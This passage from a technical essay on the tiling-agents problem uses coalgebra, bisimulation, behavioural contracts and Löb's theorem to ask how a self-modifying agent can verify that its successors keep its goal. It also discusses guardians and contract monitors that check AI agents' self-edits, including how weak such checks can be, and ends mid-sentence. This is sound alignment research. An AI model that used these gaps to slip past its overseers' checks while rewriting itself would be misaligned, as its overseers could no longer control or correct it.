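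Restricting set sizes worked for the previous model but helps much less here. An agent that accepts only countably many behaviours cannot follow the simple policy of accepting every behaviour that outputs yes, because there are uncountably many of them.

When candidates are inputs, a final coalgebra is also impossible for a reason that does not depend on size. A homomorphism h has to preserve verdicts, so X accepts Y exactly when h(X) accepts h(Y). In the system consisting of the Copier and its twin with the extra comment, each program outputs yes, accepts itself and rejects the other, so swapping them leaves the system unchanged. If a final coalgebra existed, this system would have exactly one homomorphism into it. Swapping the programs and then applying that homomorphism would also give a homomorphism, which would have to be the same one, so both programs would map to a single behaviour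 b. Because the Copier accepts itself and rejects its twin, b would have to both accept and reject itself, which is a contradiction.

Goncharov, Peressotti and colleagues make a similar argument about a small programming language with functions. Two programs x and y both run forever, so they have the same behaviour. The model contains a function that sends x to x and y to a program that halts. In a final coalgebra, that function would have to send that one behaviour to two different results. Goncharov and colleagues conclude that final coalgebras usually fail to exist once programs can be inputs to programs, and that allowing collections larger than sets would not help.

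None of this is a problem for νΦ, which is a set of programs. It becomes a problem when a designer wants a single space of behaviours in which agents both judge and are judged.

### Passing candidates as code

The simplest remedy is to keep the inputs as program texts. Goncharov, Milius and colleagues do this for languages in which programs take other programs as arguments, in *Higher-order bialgebraic semantics* (2024). They describe behaviour by a functor B(X, Y), where X is the set of possible inputs and Y the set of possible next states. Fixing X as the set of program texts leaves an ordinary functor in Y, and they use its final coalgebra as the space of behaviours. The approach first appeared in *Towards a Higher-Order Mathematical Operational Semantics* (2022).

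For the chocolate problem, one can use the functor 2 × (All → 1 + Y). A program gives its answer, and for each text it either refuses (the 1) or moves to a next state. Because All is now a fixed set, independent of Y, the circularity disappears and a final coalgebra exists.

The drawback is that the behaviours now depend on how candidates are written. The Copier and its twin no longer count as equivalent, because they react differently to the text of the Copier. Peressotti has three objections to using representations of this kind. First, the resulting behaviours manipulate a stand-in for behaviour, so they are not really self-referential. Second, one needs a way to translate between behaviours and their representations, and it would hardly be complete. Third, the model depends on the syntax of one language, which makes it harder to compare systems that share a kind of behaviour but are written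 differently.

Goncharov, Milius and colleagues recover some of what is lost. Their framework, higher-order abstract GSOS, derives a language's behaviour from the rules by which its programs run. They prove that, under some conditions, replacing part of a program with an equivalent part yields an equivalent program. This guarantee would be useful for an agent that edits itself one component at a time.

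However, the rules in this framework can run an argument or pass it on but cannot inspect how it is built. The Copier compares source code and the Prover searches for proofs about source code, so neither fits directly. One could give them the code as data, as a compiler receives a program, but two equivalent programs would then be different data, and the theorem would not justify replacing one with the other.

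Even so, passing code is the natural choice for the chocolate problem. cousin_it defined X as a program that reads Y's source code, and the Copier makes the textual distinctions that Peressotti wants to remove.

### Keeping behaviours as inputs

Peressotti takes the opposite course and has systems exchange behaviours themselves. He starts with stream systems whose outputs are themselves stream systems. To an observer, two outputs are the same if they generate the same behaviour, so the alphabet A should be the set of all behaviours. But that set is the final coalgebra of the functor A × X, and the functor depends on A, so he has to define the functor and its final coalgebra together.

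In the simplest version, the most general solution is trivial because every output is another endless stream system, so no one ever sees an actual symbol and all the systems look alike. If systems can also stop, we can observe differences between them, and many behaviours appear. The answer to chocolate would likewise let us observe differences between our agents.

Peressotti uses two families of functors to solve such equations when systems are inputs as well as outputs. One comes from domain theory and the other from work on delayed recursion. Neither allows arbitrary functions between sets.

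Dana Scott founded domain theory by constructing a space X that matches its own space of functions X → X, so that every member can be applied to any member, including itself. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues, 2025) explains that this construction allows only functions that are continuous in a suitable sense, and that some computations never return a result. These limits are reasonable for agents. The behaviour that accepts exactly those behaviours that reject themselves still exists, but it never returns a result when applied to itself. The domain-theoretic versions of sets of outcomes and of probability distributions also lack some important properties of the ordinary ones, which would matter to anyone combining domains with transducers.

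The other family delays the self-reference by one step, using the later modality ▷, where ▷X means an X available one step from now. A behaviour becomes a series of finer and finer approximations. At stage 0 an agent has no information about a candidate, and at stage n + 1 it can react to what the candidate has shown by stage n. Each stage is built from earlier ones, so no set has to match the set of all functions on itself. If a verdict can be "wait one more step", the self-rejecting behaviour causes no contradiction, because it waits forever when it judges itself.

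Goncharov, Peressotti and colleagues model several languages in this way. Since no final coalgebra exists, they use a locally final one, which is a set Z with Z ≅ B(Z, Z) that is final among coalgebras whose inputs are members of Z. (In the delayed models, Z is a sequence of sets, one for each stage.) This requirement is weaker because all the systems being compared use the same inputs, so the problem of the two copiers does not arise. They prove that Z exists using Banach's fixed-point theorem. The delay ensures that the operation used to construct Z shrinks distances, so applying it repeatedly leads to a unique fixed point.

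An agent that checks a candidate for finitely many steps sees only a finite part of its behaviour, so, as with the search through chains of successors, it can show that a candidate is bad but not that it is good. Goncharov and colleagues also prove less about these models than about ordinary ones. In their untyped example, equality in the model at stage n guarantees only that two programs agree for a corresponding number of steps, and they conjecture but do not prove that Z is unique. Their method for interpreting a language's constructs in Z also requires a ranking of those constructs, which a built-in operator for unlimited recursion typically breaks.

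Their typed example suggests a remedy that uses levels instead of delay. Each program has a type, and a function's type is always more complex than the type of its inputs. In the chocolate problem, level 0 agents would only answer the chocolate question, level 1 agents would also judge level 0 agents, and so on. There are 2 possible behaviours at level 0, 2 × 2² = 8 at level 1, and 2 × 2⁸ = 512 at level 2, so the set of behaviours at each level is an ordinary finite set. But no agent can judge a candidate at its own level, so every handover goes down a level and the line of successors must end, which is also the main defect of the inductive reading.

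### Categorical models of AI agents

These tools come from the study of programming languages. Some researchers now apply category theory, the general theory of structures and maps that includes functors, directly to AI agents. In *Categorical Foundations of AI Agents*, Wang (2026) divides an agent's work into an intelligence phase, in which a user consults a large language model to produce a workflow, and an execution phase, in which the workflow runs. Wang models an agent as a set of labelled actions with an order of execution, and a workflow as the same structure with a second order for communication between parallel branches. Wang also gives coalgebras for these structures and proves that one can replace a process inside a larger process with an equivalent one.

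This model does not describe self-modification. The actions and their order are part of what defines an agent, so an agent with edited code is a different object. Wang's maps between agents compare their labels and orderings, but a map from one agent to another does not mean that the first would accept the second as its successor. One could add acceptance by treating Wang's agents as the states of a further coalgebra, whose map gives each agent its set of acceptable successors. That map would have the same form as the one for the chocolate programs, and making acceptance depend on behaviour would meet the obstacles described above.

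Abramsky and colleagues, who are interested in living systems, take a similar view of the mathematics. They place coalgebra between ordinary set theory and domain theory. It is close enough to sets to be convenient for modelling, but it can't capture the full self-reference of a language in which any program can take itself as an argument. They note that languages such as Python already let a program generate new code while it runs, but they consider how to use such a language to build models that change themselves without limit an open research topic.

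## Comparing a modified successor with the original

No procedure can determine, for every program, whether that program is good, but an agent that is already good can compare a candidate successor with itself and accept the candidate if the two are similar enough. The agent will block improvements if it requires too much similarity and let bad successors through if it requires too little.

### Four tests on one small pair

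Here are two finite-state agents to whom a host repeatedly offers chocolate.

- Easygoing waits in state E. An offer takes it to state E′, where it takes dark or milk chocolate, whichever the host hands over, and returns to E.
- Picky is an edited version of Easygoing. It waits in state P. An offer takes it either to state D, where it will take only dark chocolate, or to state M, where it will take only milk. Afterwards it returns to P.

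The strictest test is identical code, which the Copier uses. Picky fails it, as any edited version would.

Bisimulation compares behaviour instead. Write s –a→ s′ if an agent in state s can do a and move to state s′. A relation R between states is a bisimulation if, whenever R relates s to t,

1. for every step s –a→ s′ there is a step t –a→ t′ such that R relates s′ to t′, and
2. for every step t –a→ t′ there is a step s –a→ s′ such that R relates s′ to t′.

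Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them. Easygoing can take either kind of chocolate in E′, and Picky has no such state, so E and P are not bisimilar. The lecture notes *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) make the same distinction between a machine that lets the customer choose coffee or tea and one that decides internally. They also show that bisimilarity is the greatest fixed point of a monotone operator on relations. The coinduction rule therefore applies, so one can prove two states bisimilar by giving a relation that contains the pair and checking each of its pairs one step ahead.

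A simulation has to meet only condition 1. If some simulation relates s to t, then t simulates s, meaning that t can copy whatever s does. Easygoing simulates Picky because E can copy P and E′ can copy both D and M.

We can check each agent against a contract, which specifies only the behaviour that matters, instead of comparing the two agents with each other. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses the standard definition, in which a contract consists of a set A of behaviours that the agent may assume of its environment and a set G that it must guarantee. An agent satisfies the contract if each of its possible behaviours lies in G or outside A. For our pair, let the assumption be that the host always offers both kinds, and the guarantee be that the agent takes a piece after every offer. Both agents satisfy this contract.

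Two more edits to Easygoing separate the remaining tests:

| Edited version | Identical code | Bisimilar to Easygoing | Easygoing simulates it | Satisfies the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easygoing with a redundant copy of state E′ | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Picky | no | no | yes | yes |
| Adventurous, which also takes white chocolate | no | no | no | yes |

A contract can reject a successor that simulation accepts, although the table makes contracts look looser. If the host sometimes has only milk chocolate, Picky may settle on dark and take nothing. Picky then breaks a contract that Easygoing keeps, even though Easygoing still simulates Picky. Simulation forbids new actions but never requires any, so an agent that freezes after its first offer passes. Testing simulation in both directions doesn't fix this. Suppose an edited Easygoing freezes after some offers and otherwise behaves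 as before. Each version simulates the other, and only bisimulation detects the freezing.

For chocolate programs, we can repair simulation by also requiring equal answers. X simulates Y if they give the same answer to chocolate and, for every program Y accepts, X accepts one that simulates it. This definition is also coinductive. Any program that a good program simulates is then itself good. To prove this, let S be the set of programs that some good program simulates. If Y is in S, some good X simulates it, so Y answers yes to chocolate because X does. Each program Y accepts is simulated by a program X accepts, which is good because X is good. So everything Y accepts is in S, and hence S ⊆ Φ(S).

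### Sameness against improvement

Bisimulation lets an agent reorganise its code. A weaker version also ignores internal steps, so a program that pauses to compute between two visible actions counts as equivalent to one that doesn't. *Operational methods in semantics* also defines expansion, a one-sided relation between two systems that do the same task, where one may need more internal steps than the other. An agent could use expansion to approve a faster version of itself.

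When checking a relation in such a proof, replacing states with others already known to be weakly bisimilar to them can give false results. The notes show that this shortcut can "prove" that a program that takes one internal step and then acts is equivalent to a program that never does anything. The false proof uses a relation containing only this pair of programs. After the internal step, the first program is ready to act, but the shortcut replaces it with its starting state, which the relation already pairs with the idle program. An agent relying on this shortcut could mistake an active successor for an inert one.

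Every form of bisimulation requires visible behaviour to stay the same, though, and most worthwhile improvements change it. A chess program that finds a better move is not bisimilar to its predecessor. Simulation is looser, but only in allowing the successor to do less than the original. A parent that checked bisimilarity would also learn how the successor responds in every situation, which conflicts with the Vingean principle that a parent cannot predict a smarter successor's exact acts. *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a companion to the original chocolate post, describes the difficulty as being unable to fully understand another agent as powerful and complex as oneself.

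Another 2017 post, *A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem*, reaches the same limit by a different method. Its agent answers a series of hard mathematical questions and designs a successor after each one. The agent chooses which internal program will do the work without considering the question, so every copy makes the same choice. It will approve removing an inefficiency that provably doesn't affect this choice. In a comment, the author concludes that the next version of the problem should require nontrivial self-improvement, but admits having no idea how to formalize that.

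A contract allows the successor to improve, and checking against it doesn't require predicting what the successor will do. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a refund agent that must stay within an authorised limit. Their system, ContrAgent, compiles each contract into a small automaton that checks the agent's actions as it proposes them. The contracts are kept separate from the agent's model, so they can still apply after the model is replaced. But someone must write the contract first, and it covers only what its author thought to include. *No Accidental Software* (2026), which is about rewriting existing programs, lists unspecified behaviours that users may come to depend on, such as ordering, timing and the wording of error messages.

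The test applied to a working self-editing agent may check very little. In *Exo*, Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues (2026) let an agent rewrite its harness, the code that assembles a language model's input and carries out its actions. A guardian outside the editable code accepts or rejects every replacement. By default it checks only that the new version builds, so it would accept a version that builds and then refuses all chocolate. The edits still brought improvements that bisimulation would have blocked. On one set of coding tasks, the self-editing agent used 15% fewer shell steps than the same agent without editing, and both resolved every issue.

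The fixed guardian also removes the circularity. The same guardian checks every version, so the requirement that all successors pass doesn't depend on how any successor judges others. However, the agent can never improve the guardian. In the chocolate problem, each program judges the next, and a contract that only required saying yes to chocolate would allow a program that says yes but hands over to one that says no. The contract also has to cover which programs the successor accepts, which brings back the circular definition of Good.

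### Wei Dai's subset rule

Wei Dai's rule from *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* turns this requirement into a comparison. Write acc(X) for the set of programs that X accepts. The Subsetter says yes to chocolate and accepts Y exactly when Peano arithmetic proves that

Y says yes to chocolate, and acc(Y) ⊆ acc(Subsetter).

The Subsetter can mention its own acceptances because a program can contain a description of its own source code.

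*The Subsetter is good.* Let S consist of the Subsetter and every program it accepts.

1. The Subsetter says yes, and everything it accepts is in S by definition.
2. Let Y be a program it accepts. Peano arithmetic proves that Y says yes and that acc(Y) ⊆ acc(Subsetter). Now assume that Peano arithmetic is sound, meaning that what it proves is true. Then Y really does say yes and accepts only members of S.

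So S ⊆ Φ(S), and by coinduction every member of S is good.

Step 2 is the only step that needs soundness, and consistency would not be enough. For example, adding the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic gives a theory that is consistent, by Gödel's theorem. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, says yes to chocolate once it finds one, and accepts no successors. The theory proves that this program says yes, so a Subsetter using the theory would accept it, but the search never ends and the program never says yes.

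*The Subsetter accepts itself.* When Y is the Subsetter, Peano arithmetic has to prove that the Subsetter outputs yes, which follows from its code, and that acc(Subsetter) ⊆ acc(Subsetter), which is true of any set. The proof doesn't need the claim that the Subsetter is good, whereas the Prover needs such a claim about itself, which Löb's theorem blocks.

The Subsetter also accepts the Refuser, since the empty set is a subset of every set. It accepts the Copier too, because it does so exactly when Peano arithmetic proves that it does, and by Löb's theorem any sentence of that kind is provable.

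### Counting steps to failure

cousin_it's own rule compares how soon each program could fail. The Step-Counter says yes to chocolate and accepts Y exactly when Peano arithmetic proves that, for every n, if the Step-Counter cannot lose within n steps, then neither can Y. Steps again count along the line of successors. cousin_it glosses the condition as "X doesn't move toward losing".

The Step-Counter accepts itself, because "if it cannot lose within n steps, it cannot lose within n steps" is trivial. It is also good, by induction on n. It cannot lose in one step, because it says yes. Suppose that it cannot lose within n steps. If Peano arithmetic is sound, then no program it accepts can lose within n steps either, so the Step-Counter cannot lose within n + 1 steps. It therefore cannot lose within any finite number of steps, which means it is good.

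This proof relies on finitely many rounds of striking out being enough for the chocolate goal. That isn't true of every goal, as the Launcher example showed, so the subset argument is safer to copy.

cousin_it reported finding a program that the step rule accepts and the subset rule rejects, but withheld it so that readers could enjoy the search. Here is one, built from two programs that consult the oracle:

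- Inner says yes to chocolate exactly when Peano arithmetic does not prove 0 = 1. It accepts no successors.
- Outer always says yes to chocolate. It accepts Inner exactly when Peano arithmetic does not prove 0 = 1, and it accepts nothing else.

Peano arithmetic can prove that Outer is good, because Inner outputs yes if Peano arithmetic is consistent, and Outer accepts no program if it isn't. The Step-Counter accepts every provably good program, so it accepts Outer. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that Inner outputs yes, and the Subsetter rejects Inner. Since Outer accepts Inner and the Subsetter doesn't, acc(Outer) is not a subset of acc(Subsetter). A sound theory cannot prove that it is, so the Subsetter rejects Outer.

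In the other direction, the Step-Counter accepts everything that the Subsetter accepts. Call this claim K. If Peano arithmetic proves K, then for any Y that the Subsetter accepts, it also proves that Y says yes and accepts only programs that the Step-Counter accepts. Y then cannot lose sooner than the Step-Counter, so the Step-Counter accepts Y. Peano arithmetic can carry out this argument, so it proves "if K is provable, then K", and Löb's theorem gives K. So the Step-Counter accepts the Subsetter, even though the Subsetter rejects the Step-Counter because of Outer.

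### What a computer can decide

For finite-state agents, partition refinement computes bisimilarity. *Distributed Coalgebraic Partition Refinement* (2022) describes the method: treat all states as equivalent at first, then keep splitting groups whose members one can tell apart. On Easygoing and Picky it runs as follows:

1. Start with one group, {E, E′, P, D, M}.
2. Split by the available actions. E and P allow an offer, E′ allows both kinds of chocolate, D only dark and M only milk. The groups are {E, P}, {E′}, {D} and {M}.
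3. Split by where each action leads. An offer takes E to the group {E′}, but takes P to {D} or {M}. E and P separate, so the agents are not bisimilar.

The procedure always stops on a finite system, because every round that changes anything increases the number of groups, which cannot exceed the number of states (*Endpoint Sufficiency Behavioral Quotients*, 2026). The result also shows a designer why the test rejected Picky. The property "after some offer, both dark and milk are available" holds at E but fails at P.

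An early algorithm by Kanellakis and Smolka takes time proportional to m·n for n states and m transitions. *Fast Coalgebraic Bisimilarity Minimization* (2022) gives one that examines states about m log n times in total. With a million states and ten million transitions, m·n is ten trillion and m log n is about two hundred million. Coalgebra is useful here because *Efficient and Modular Coalgebraic Partition Refinement* (2018) supplies one algorithm that works for many types of system. Memory remains a bottleneck for large systems.

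No such algorithm exists for arbitrary programs. By Rice's theorem, if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. Behaving like a given X is such a property. The earlier halting-problem argument also applies, using a program that runs a computation M, discards the result, and then behaves exactly like X. If X answers at least one question, this program is equivalent to X if and only if M halts.

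Both 2017 rules avoid this limit by recognising only some of the acceptable successors. They still rely on the oracle, unless each candidate must supply a proof of the required comparison.

### Successors that are nearly the same

When agents act partly at random, bisimilarity requires the probabilities to match exactly, so even a difference in the ninth decimal place rules it out. Behavioural distances replace the yes-or-no answer with a number. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, study the most common one. Each state has a label and fixed probabilities of moving to other states. If two states have different labels, their distance is 1. Otherwise, it is the smallest average distance that can be achieved by pairing up their possible next states. The definition is circular, and this time the least solution is the right one.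 Two states have distance 0 exactly when they are bisimilar, and the distance limits how much they can differ on any property in a matching logic.

Suppose the original always says yes to chocolate, and its successor does too, except that at each step it has probability ε of moving to a state labelled no. Their distance d satisfies

d = ε × 1 + (1 − ε) × d.

If ε = 0, every number solves this equation, and the least solution is 0. If ε is positive, the only solution is 1. The distance is the probability of eventually seeing a difference, and even a one-in-a-million risk at each step approaches certainty as the steps continue.

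Fatmi and colleagues investigate jumps of this kind because people usually estimate probabilities from data. In their opening example, two pairs of states each have distance 0.05. After a tiny change in the probabilities, one distance rises slightly and the other jumps to 1. They prove that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a distance is at risk of jumping, and in their experiments this check took little time compared with computing the distance.

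Other distances measure the deviation at each step. *Computing Distinguishing Formulae for Threshold-Based Behavioural Distances* (2026) describes ε-bisimulation, which allows probabilities to differ by up to ε. The distance is the smallest ε that works (strictly, the infimum). Under this measure, the successor with a one-in-a-million risk is one millionth away from the original, which is sensible for an agent that will run briefly but misleading for one meant to run forever. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, use a metric that tracks rewards instead. Closer states have more similar best achievable values, which gives bounds on what an agent loses by carrying a policy from one environment to another.

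Small distances can also add up along a line of successors. If each handover may change behaviour by up to 0.01, the total change after a hundred handovers is only guaranteed to be at most 1, which excludes nothing. The allowance therefore has to shrink. If it starts at 0.005 and halves at each later handover, the total always stays below 0.01. A reader of *Working through a small tiling result* proposed a similar budget for the probability that each generation stops accepting chocolate. James Payor agreed that realistic settings may need probabilities, but asked what reason an agent would have to trust the distribution they came from.

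## Accepting successors by proof, and Löb's theorem

The 2017 rules approve a successor by comparing it with the program already in charge. An agent could instead look for a proof that the successor itself is good. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such agents in the 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. These agents take an action, including building a successor, only if they have a proof that it serves their goal.

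Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give a concrete design in which a fallback policy supplies a default action, which may be to do nothing. The suggester, a clever component that the designers don't fully trust, may propose another action along with a formal proof that it is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof, takes the suggested action if the proof is valid, and otherwise takes the default. The agent never does worse than its default, provided that everything provable in the formal theory used for the proofs is true.

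A problem arises when the suggested action is to become a new agent of the same design. The suggester must then prove that the new agent will do no worse than its own default. The obvious proof is the argument just given, but that argument includes the proviso about the theory, which the theory cannot prove about itself.

### Why the Prover rejects itself

Let T be Peano arithmetic. In the chocolate problem, the Prover says yes to chocolate and accepts a successor Y exactly when T ⊢ Good(Y). Payor's finite chains let us write Good as a sentence of arithmetic. Let the Abstainer be a program that says no to chocolate and accepts no successors. Suppose T ⊢ Good(Prover).

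1. T proves that a good program accepts only good programs. So for every Y, T proves that if the Prover accepts Y, then Good(Y).
2. "The Prover accepts Y" means □Good(Y). So T ⊢ □Good(Y) → Good(Y) for every Y.
3. Let Y be the Abstainer. T proves that the Abstainer is not good, so in T the sentence Good(Abstainer) is equivalent to ⊥. Step 2 becomes T ⊢ □⊥ → ⊥.
4. By Löb's theorem, T ⊢ ⊥, so T is inconsistent.

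Since T is consistent, it does not prove Good(Prover), so the Prover rejects an exact copy of itself. *Working through a small tiling result* gives this derivation.

The Prover is nevertheless good, as we can show by coinduction. Let S consist of the Prover and all good programs. The Prover says yes, and if T is sound, everything it accepts is good and so belongs to S. Hence S ⊆ Φ(S). We can give this proof because we believe that T is sound, but it can't be carried out in T.

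The same reasoning applies to any program X, not only the Prover, for which T proves "if T is inconsistent, X accepts the Abstainer". T then also proves that if X is good, T is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem T cannot prove that X is good. Every program that accepts successors based on proofs in T meets this condition, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including whatever the program requires of the Abstainer. T therefore cannot prove that the Subsetter or the Step-Counter is good, even though each accepts itself.

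### Inside Löb's theorem

The attempts to get past the obstacle interfere with Löb's theorem at different points, so its proof is worth seeing. It uses three facts about provability:

- Necessitation: if T ⊢ B, then T ⊢ □B.
- Distribution: T ⊢ □(B → C) → (□B → □C).
- Positive introspection: T ⊢ □B → □□B.

It also needs a sentence ψ that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then A". Gödel's technique for self-reference produces a ψ for which T ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → A). Suppose that T ⊢ □A → A.

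1. T ⊢ ψ → (□ψ → A), which is half of the equivalence.
2. T ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □A), by necessitation and two uses of distribution.
3. T ⊢ □ψ → □□ψ, by positive introspection.
4. T ⊢ □ψ → □A, from steps 2 and 3.
5. T ⊢ □ψ → A, from step 4 and the supposition.
6. T ⊢ ψ, because step 5 is the other side of the equivalence.
7. T ⊢ □ψ, by necessitation.
8. T ⊢ A, from steps 5 and 7.

Löb's theorem also guards against proofs that rest on an endless chain of trust. In *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, Benja Fallenstein imagines a mathematician who proved a theorem by using the fact that her advisor had proved it. The advisor had relied on his own advisor in the same way, and so on without end, so nobody ever proved the theorem directly. This can't happen in Peano arithmetic, because each mathematician could rely only on proofs in a weaker system than her own, and the line of advisors would have to stop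 somewhere. Fallenstein and Soares describe a similar failure in agents, the procrastination paradox, where each agent in an endless line leaves a task to the next.

### A rule that accepts everything

cousin_it's first attempt at a repair in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* borrowed an idea from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem then supplies the proofs, and both cooperate. The corresponding program here, which we can call the Implier, says yes to chocolate and accepts Y exactly when

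T ⊢ Good(Implier) → Good(Y).

This looks promising because the Implier accepts every program that T proves good, and it also accepts itself, since "if it is good, it is good" is trivial.

Unfortunately, the Implier accepts every other program too. Take any Y, and let C be the sentence Good(Implier) → Good(Y). If C is provable, the Implier accepts Y. Then if the Implier is good, so is Y, which is C. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T ⊢ □C → C, and Löb's theorem gives T ⊢ C. Since Y was arbitrary, the Implier accepts even the Abstainer. In that case, C is true only because the Implier isn't good.

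This argument does not apply to the Step-Counter, which accepts Y if T proves that, for every n, Y cannot lose within n steps unless the Step-Counter can. If the Step-Counter accepts Y and cannot lose within n steps, it follows only that Y cannot lose within n − 1 steps, because Y comes one handover later. So T has no proof of □C → C for the Step-Counter's version of C, and Löb's theorem requires such a proof.

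### Weaker and weaker theories

Löb's theorem limits how far an agent can trust its own theory, but the agent can still trust a weaker one. Fallenstein and Soares describe the simplest way to use this. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus all axioms of the form "if Tₙ proves A, then A". Prover-n is the Prover that uses Tₙ. Prover-7 accepts Prover-6, because T₇ has the axioms needed to prove it good, and Prover-6 accepts Prover-5 for the same reason. After seven handovers the sequence reaches Prover-0, which cannot approve another program of its own kind. Starting from a higher number only delays this, even if the numbering continues into the infinite ordinals, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

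Each handover also loses some mathematics. Consider a program that accepts no successors and outputs yes exactly when T₆ is consistent. Prover-7 accepts this program, but Prover-6 doesn't. *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* uses a version of the problem, taken from a talk by Yudkowsky, that requires the replacement to believe in as much mathematics as the original. This repair fails that requirement at the first handover.

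We can also number the theories the other way, so that each has axioms for accepting what the next one proves and there is no last theory. Let Tₙ now be Peano arithmetic plus all axioms of the form "if Tₙ₊₁ proves A, then A". Like the definition of Good, this is circular and has no base case. *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined* (Stiennon, 2013) reports a result by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this kind, so we don't have to choose among solutions here.

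But all the theories in that sequence are inconsistent. Let A be the sentence "every Tₙ is inconsistent", and suppose Peano arithmetic proves A. Each Tₙ includes Peano arithmetic, so it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. By its axioms it also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so every Tₙ is inconsistent, which is A. This argument can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, so Peano arithmetic proves □A → A, and by Löb's theorem it proves A.

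Yudkowsky and Herreshoff blocked the argument for inconsistency by making each theory's trust in the next conditional. Let γ(n) be the statement "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC", and let Tₙ trust Tₙ₊₁ only if γ(n) holds. Peano arithmetic can check γ(n) mechanically for any particular n, so an agent can always confirm the condition when it needs to trust its successor. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove that γ(n) holds for every n, since that would prove ZFC consistent. It therefore cannot prove that every theory in the sequence trusts the next, which the argument requires.

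Fallenstein (2013) points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that these theories are consistent but unsound. T₀ proves that some number encodes a contradiction in ZFC. A Prover using T₀ would therefore make the same mistake as a Subsetter with an unsound theory, and accept a program that outputs yes only after finding such a contradiction.

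Fallenstein and Paul Christiano found a sound sequence by reducing the trust. Their Tₙ is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "if γ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". To show that T₀ is consistent, suppose first that ZFC is inconsistent. Then some smallest n encodes a contradiction, the extra axiom of Tₙ is trivially true, and Tₙ is equivalent to Peano arithmetic. Tₙ₋₁ is then equivalent to Peano arithmetic plus the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and so on up to T₀. ZFC proves all of these theories consistent, so it proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent". Now suppose that T₀ is inconsistent. ZFC could prove this by checking the contradiction, and would then prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. The later theories are also consistent, because if Tₙ₊₁ contained a contradiction, Tₙ would prove both that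 it did and that it didn't.

Trusting that the next theory is consistent is enough to trust its proofs of any statement of the form "every number passes this mechanical check". If such a statement is false, some number fails, and Tₙ₊₁ can prove that it fails, so Tₙ₊₁ would be inconsistent if it also proved the statement. Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world", as long as a bounded computation can determine whether the world still exists at a given time. The chocolate goal qualifies if we count only an actual "no" as a failure and every program accepts its successors by completing a finite search. Under those conditions, Prover-0 accepts Prover-1, which accepts Prover-2, and so on without end.

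The theories still get weaker, but not by much. Fallenstein shows that from some point onwards they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength, because ordinals cannot decrease forever. A more awkward problem is that the agent can never approve of staying as it is. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a MIRI workshop, notes that most logical agents with a strict safety requirement want to destroy themselves, because they can't prove that they will be safe in the future. An agent with an endless sequence of ever-weaker theories can rewrite itself instead, but it wants to do so every time it examines its own code.

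### Safety for an unspecified number of steps

The other construction in the 2013 paper, parametric polymorphism, lets every agent in the line use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, and each agent has to prove only that its actions are safe for κ steps.

Let Safe(Y, n) mean that Y cannot lose within n steps, counted along the line of successors as before. Safe(Y, 0) is always true, and Safe(Y, n + 1) holds when Y says yes and Safe(Z, n) holds for every Z that Y accepts. The theory T_κ consists of Peano arithmetic, the new symbol κ, and all axioms of the form

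if κ > 0, then for every Y, if T_κ proves φ(Y, κ), then φ(Y, κ − 1).

T_κ thus trusts its own proofs, but each use of that trust reduces κ by one. Induction on the value of κ shows that T_κ is consistent. If κ = 0, the axioms are trivially true. If they are true for κ = n, then everything T_κ proves is true for κ = n. This is what the axioms require when κ = n + 1, so they are true for that value as well. The axioms are therefore true for every value of κ.

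Now let the κ-Prover say yes to chocolate and accept Y exactly when T_κ ⊢ Safe(Y, κ). It accepts itself, because T_κ proves Safe(κ-Prover, κ) as follows:

1. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ > 0, let Y be a program that the κ-Prover accepts. Then T_κ proves Safe(Y, κ), so by the axioms Safe(Y, κ − 1) holds.
3. The κ-Prover says yes, and everything it accepts is safe for κ − 1 steps. So the κ-Prover is safe for κ steps.

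The κ-Prover is also good. Since the axioms are true for every value of κ, a proof of Safe(Y, κ) shows that Y cannot lose within any finite number of steps, which makes Y good. When κ > 0, T_κ proves that Peano arithmetic is sound, which is enough for the κ-Prover to accept the Prover, the Subsetter and the Step-Counter.

The agent itself can't be sure that the line is safe. T_κ can't rule out that κ is 0, in which case "safe for κ steps" guarantees nothing. Our assurance comes from an argument about all the values of κ, which T_κ can't reproduce. *Vingean Reflection* raises a different problem. An agent facing a hard decision sees a copy of itself, in the same situation, choose action *a*. The agent knows that the copy takes only actions it has proved safe, so it could save time by choosing *a* too. Under parametric polymorphism it can't do this, because it trusts copies only about later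 decisions. A reader replied that the agent shouldn't copy, because anyone who could predict its behaviour might tell it that it was about to do *a*, and it would conclude that *a* was safe and do it, whatever *a* was. The post now stipulates that the copy reached its decision without imitating anyone.

Researchers later implemented a version of parametric polymorphism in the HOL4 proof assistant.

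### Payor's definition

James Payor's repair in *Working through a small tiling result* leaves the theory alone and changes what the agent has to prove. Write Good* for the new property:

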